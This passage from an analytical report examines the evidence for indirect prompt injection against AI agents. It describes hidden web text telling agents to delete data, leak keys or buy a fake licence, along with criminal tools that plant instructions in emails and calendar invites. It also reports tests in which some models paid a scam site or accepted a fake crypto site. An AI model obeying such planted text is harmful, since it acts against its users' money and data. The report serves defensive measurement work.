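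Unit 42 concludes that attackers are using prompt injection, but it knows of no confirmed case in which planted text fooled an ad checker in real use. It rates each case's severity by what the prompt's author intended because it has little information about which attempts worked. A hidden comment that tells an AI to delete its database therefore counts as "critical" even if no AI would obey it. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2 percent of Unit 42's detections, and requests for irrelevant output made up 28.6 percent.

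Another security company, Forcepoint, published ten cases on 22 April 2026 in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. They include attempts to obtain a secret access key, delete what looks like a backup folder and collect donations. One page contained instructions for assistants to refuse questions about its content on copyright grounds and write a poem about corn instead.

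Sewani noticed the same wording on several sites and took it as a sign of organised tools. That is possible, but people could also have copied the wording from one another, as they do with well-known jokes. Google thought most of the malicious prompts it saw came from individual site owners running experiments or pranks. According to Help Net Security, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

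The strongest evidence of criminal intent comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The security company found a site posing as software documentation. Whoever made it used hidden text to tell AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. They had also worked to get the site ranked in search results and had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

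Zscaler tested the site on an agent that had a payment tool and no spending limit, but no real money. The agent paid with 4 of 26 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That rate is much higher than in Khodayari and colleagues' trials, perhaps because the request fitted the agent's task. A programmer's assistant might reasonably buy a licence, but an assistant writing a summary has no reason to return random numbers.

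A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for models to rank it as the official one. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another.

These lists overlap, so adding their totals would count some cases twice. The page with the $5,000 request is in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's, and the running-shoe site is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's.

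### Criminal tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell tools for making planted text. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for software that generates emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The calendar tool exploits calendars that add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant may read the text without any action by the victim.

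An advertisement for a tool does not show that the tool works. Proofpoint, a security company, calls these methods experimental and doubts that an assistant would process the hidden text in one sample PDF. It had not seen criminals use hidden instructions in email regularly or on a large scale. It suspects criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people directly still works so well.

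Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported on these tools in August. The article draws on Proofpoint's research, so it isn't independent evidence that criminals have adopted them.

### Whether anyone has lost money

None of these reports documents a theft that depended on an assistant following planted text. The fake licence site comes closest, because its owner's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments. But SC Media reports that none matched the 0.0012 ether (a few dollars) that the site requested. The payments were larger, and Zscaler suggests that the owner may have used the wallet in earlier scams.

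Even a payment of exactly the right amount would not have proved that an AI was deceived, because the site showed the same payment options to human visitors, and one of them could have sent it. The absence of a matching payment doesn't rule out a theft, since the site also accepted cards, and card payments aren't publicly recorded as cryptocurrency transfers are.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another AI-written entry in its incident monitor, says the two Zscaler cases resulted in financial losses. Zscaler's report describes no such losses. Its phrase "measurable real-world impact" could easily be read to mean that people had been robbed, but the measurements came from Zscaler's own tests, which used no real money.

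The reports of leaks through Microsoft 365 Copilot and other products don't fill this gap, because they describe researchers' demonstrations rather than thefts.

### What the counts miss

Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound because their search for familiar phrases could miss unusual wording, languages other than English, disguised text and instructions inside images. This kind of search also finds commands rather than false claims. Recent models have resisted planted commands much better than planted falsehoods, so the scans are counting the type of text that now works less well.

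Keyword searches also produce many false matches. As Sewani points out, people who warn about prompt injection use the same phrases as people who attempt it. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57 percent of their matches from Common Crawl. Without this check, their count would have been more than twice as high. Some cases are hard to classify even by hand. For example, Unit 42's own article opens with a purely protective instruction for AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not follow them.

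Researchers could estimate how many planted prompts the keyword searches miss by examining a random sample of pages in full. At eight prompts per million pages, they would need to read about 1.2 million pages to find ten of the kind already known. An AI classifier could read that many, but if it wrongly flagged one page in ten thousand, it would produce about 120 false alarms alongside the ten real prompts. People could check those 130 pages by hand, so the exercise seems feasible, and it might reveal types of planted text that nobody has thought to search for.

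Some planted text never reaches a public archive. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that refuse automated visitors, which excludes most social media. Google says it has seen prompt injection on social media and is saving it for a separate study. A site can also use cloaking to hide planted text from the archive's crawler.

Private email, calendars and shared files are a larger gap in the evidence, because assistants that read them often also have access to valuable data. Microsoft found its 50 promotional prompts by examining links in email, which a scan of web pages would not have covered. The total number of planted emails is unknown, and the rate of eight per million can't be used to estimate it. Email also lets attackers choose their victims instead of reaching whoever happens to visit a website.

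Victims may not notice an attack, especially if it only led to a worse recommendation. A $3 licence fee might go unnoticed among a company's software bills. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the scammers may have chosen small amounts to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Even a victim who notices missing money may blame a stolen password or a mistake by the assistant.

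The companies that run assistants could measure much more than outside researchers can. Their records may contain both the text a model read and what it did next, so they could search for actions that match a web page's instructions rather than the user's request. But they would have to examine private conversations, and they have little incentive to publish a count of their own products' failures. Banks and employers would still have to supply further evidence, because an assistant's records can show that it sent a payment but not whether the user wanted to make it.
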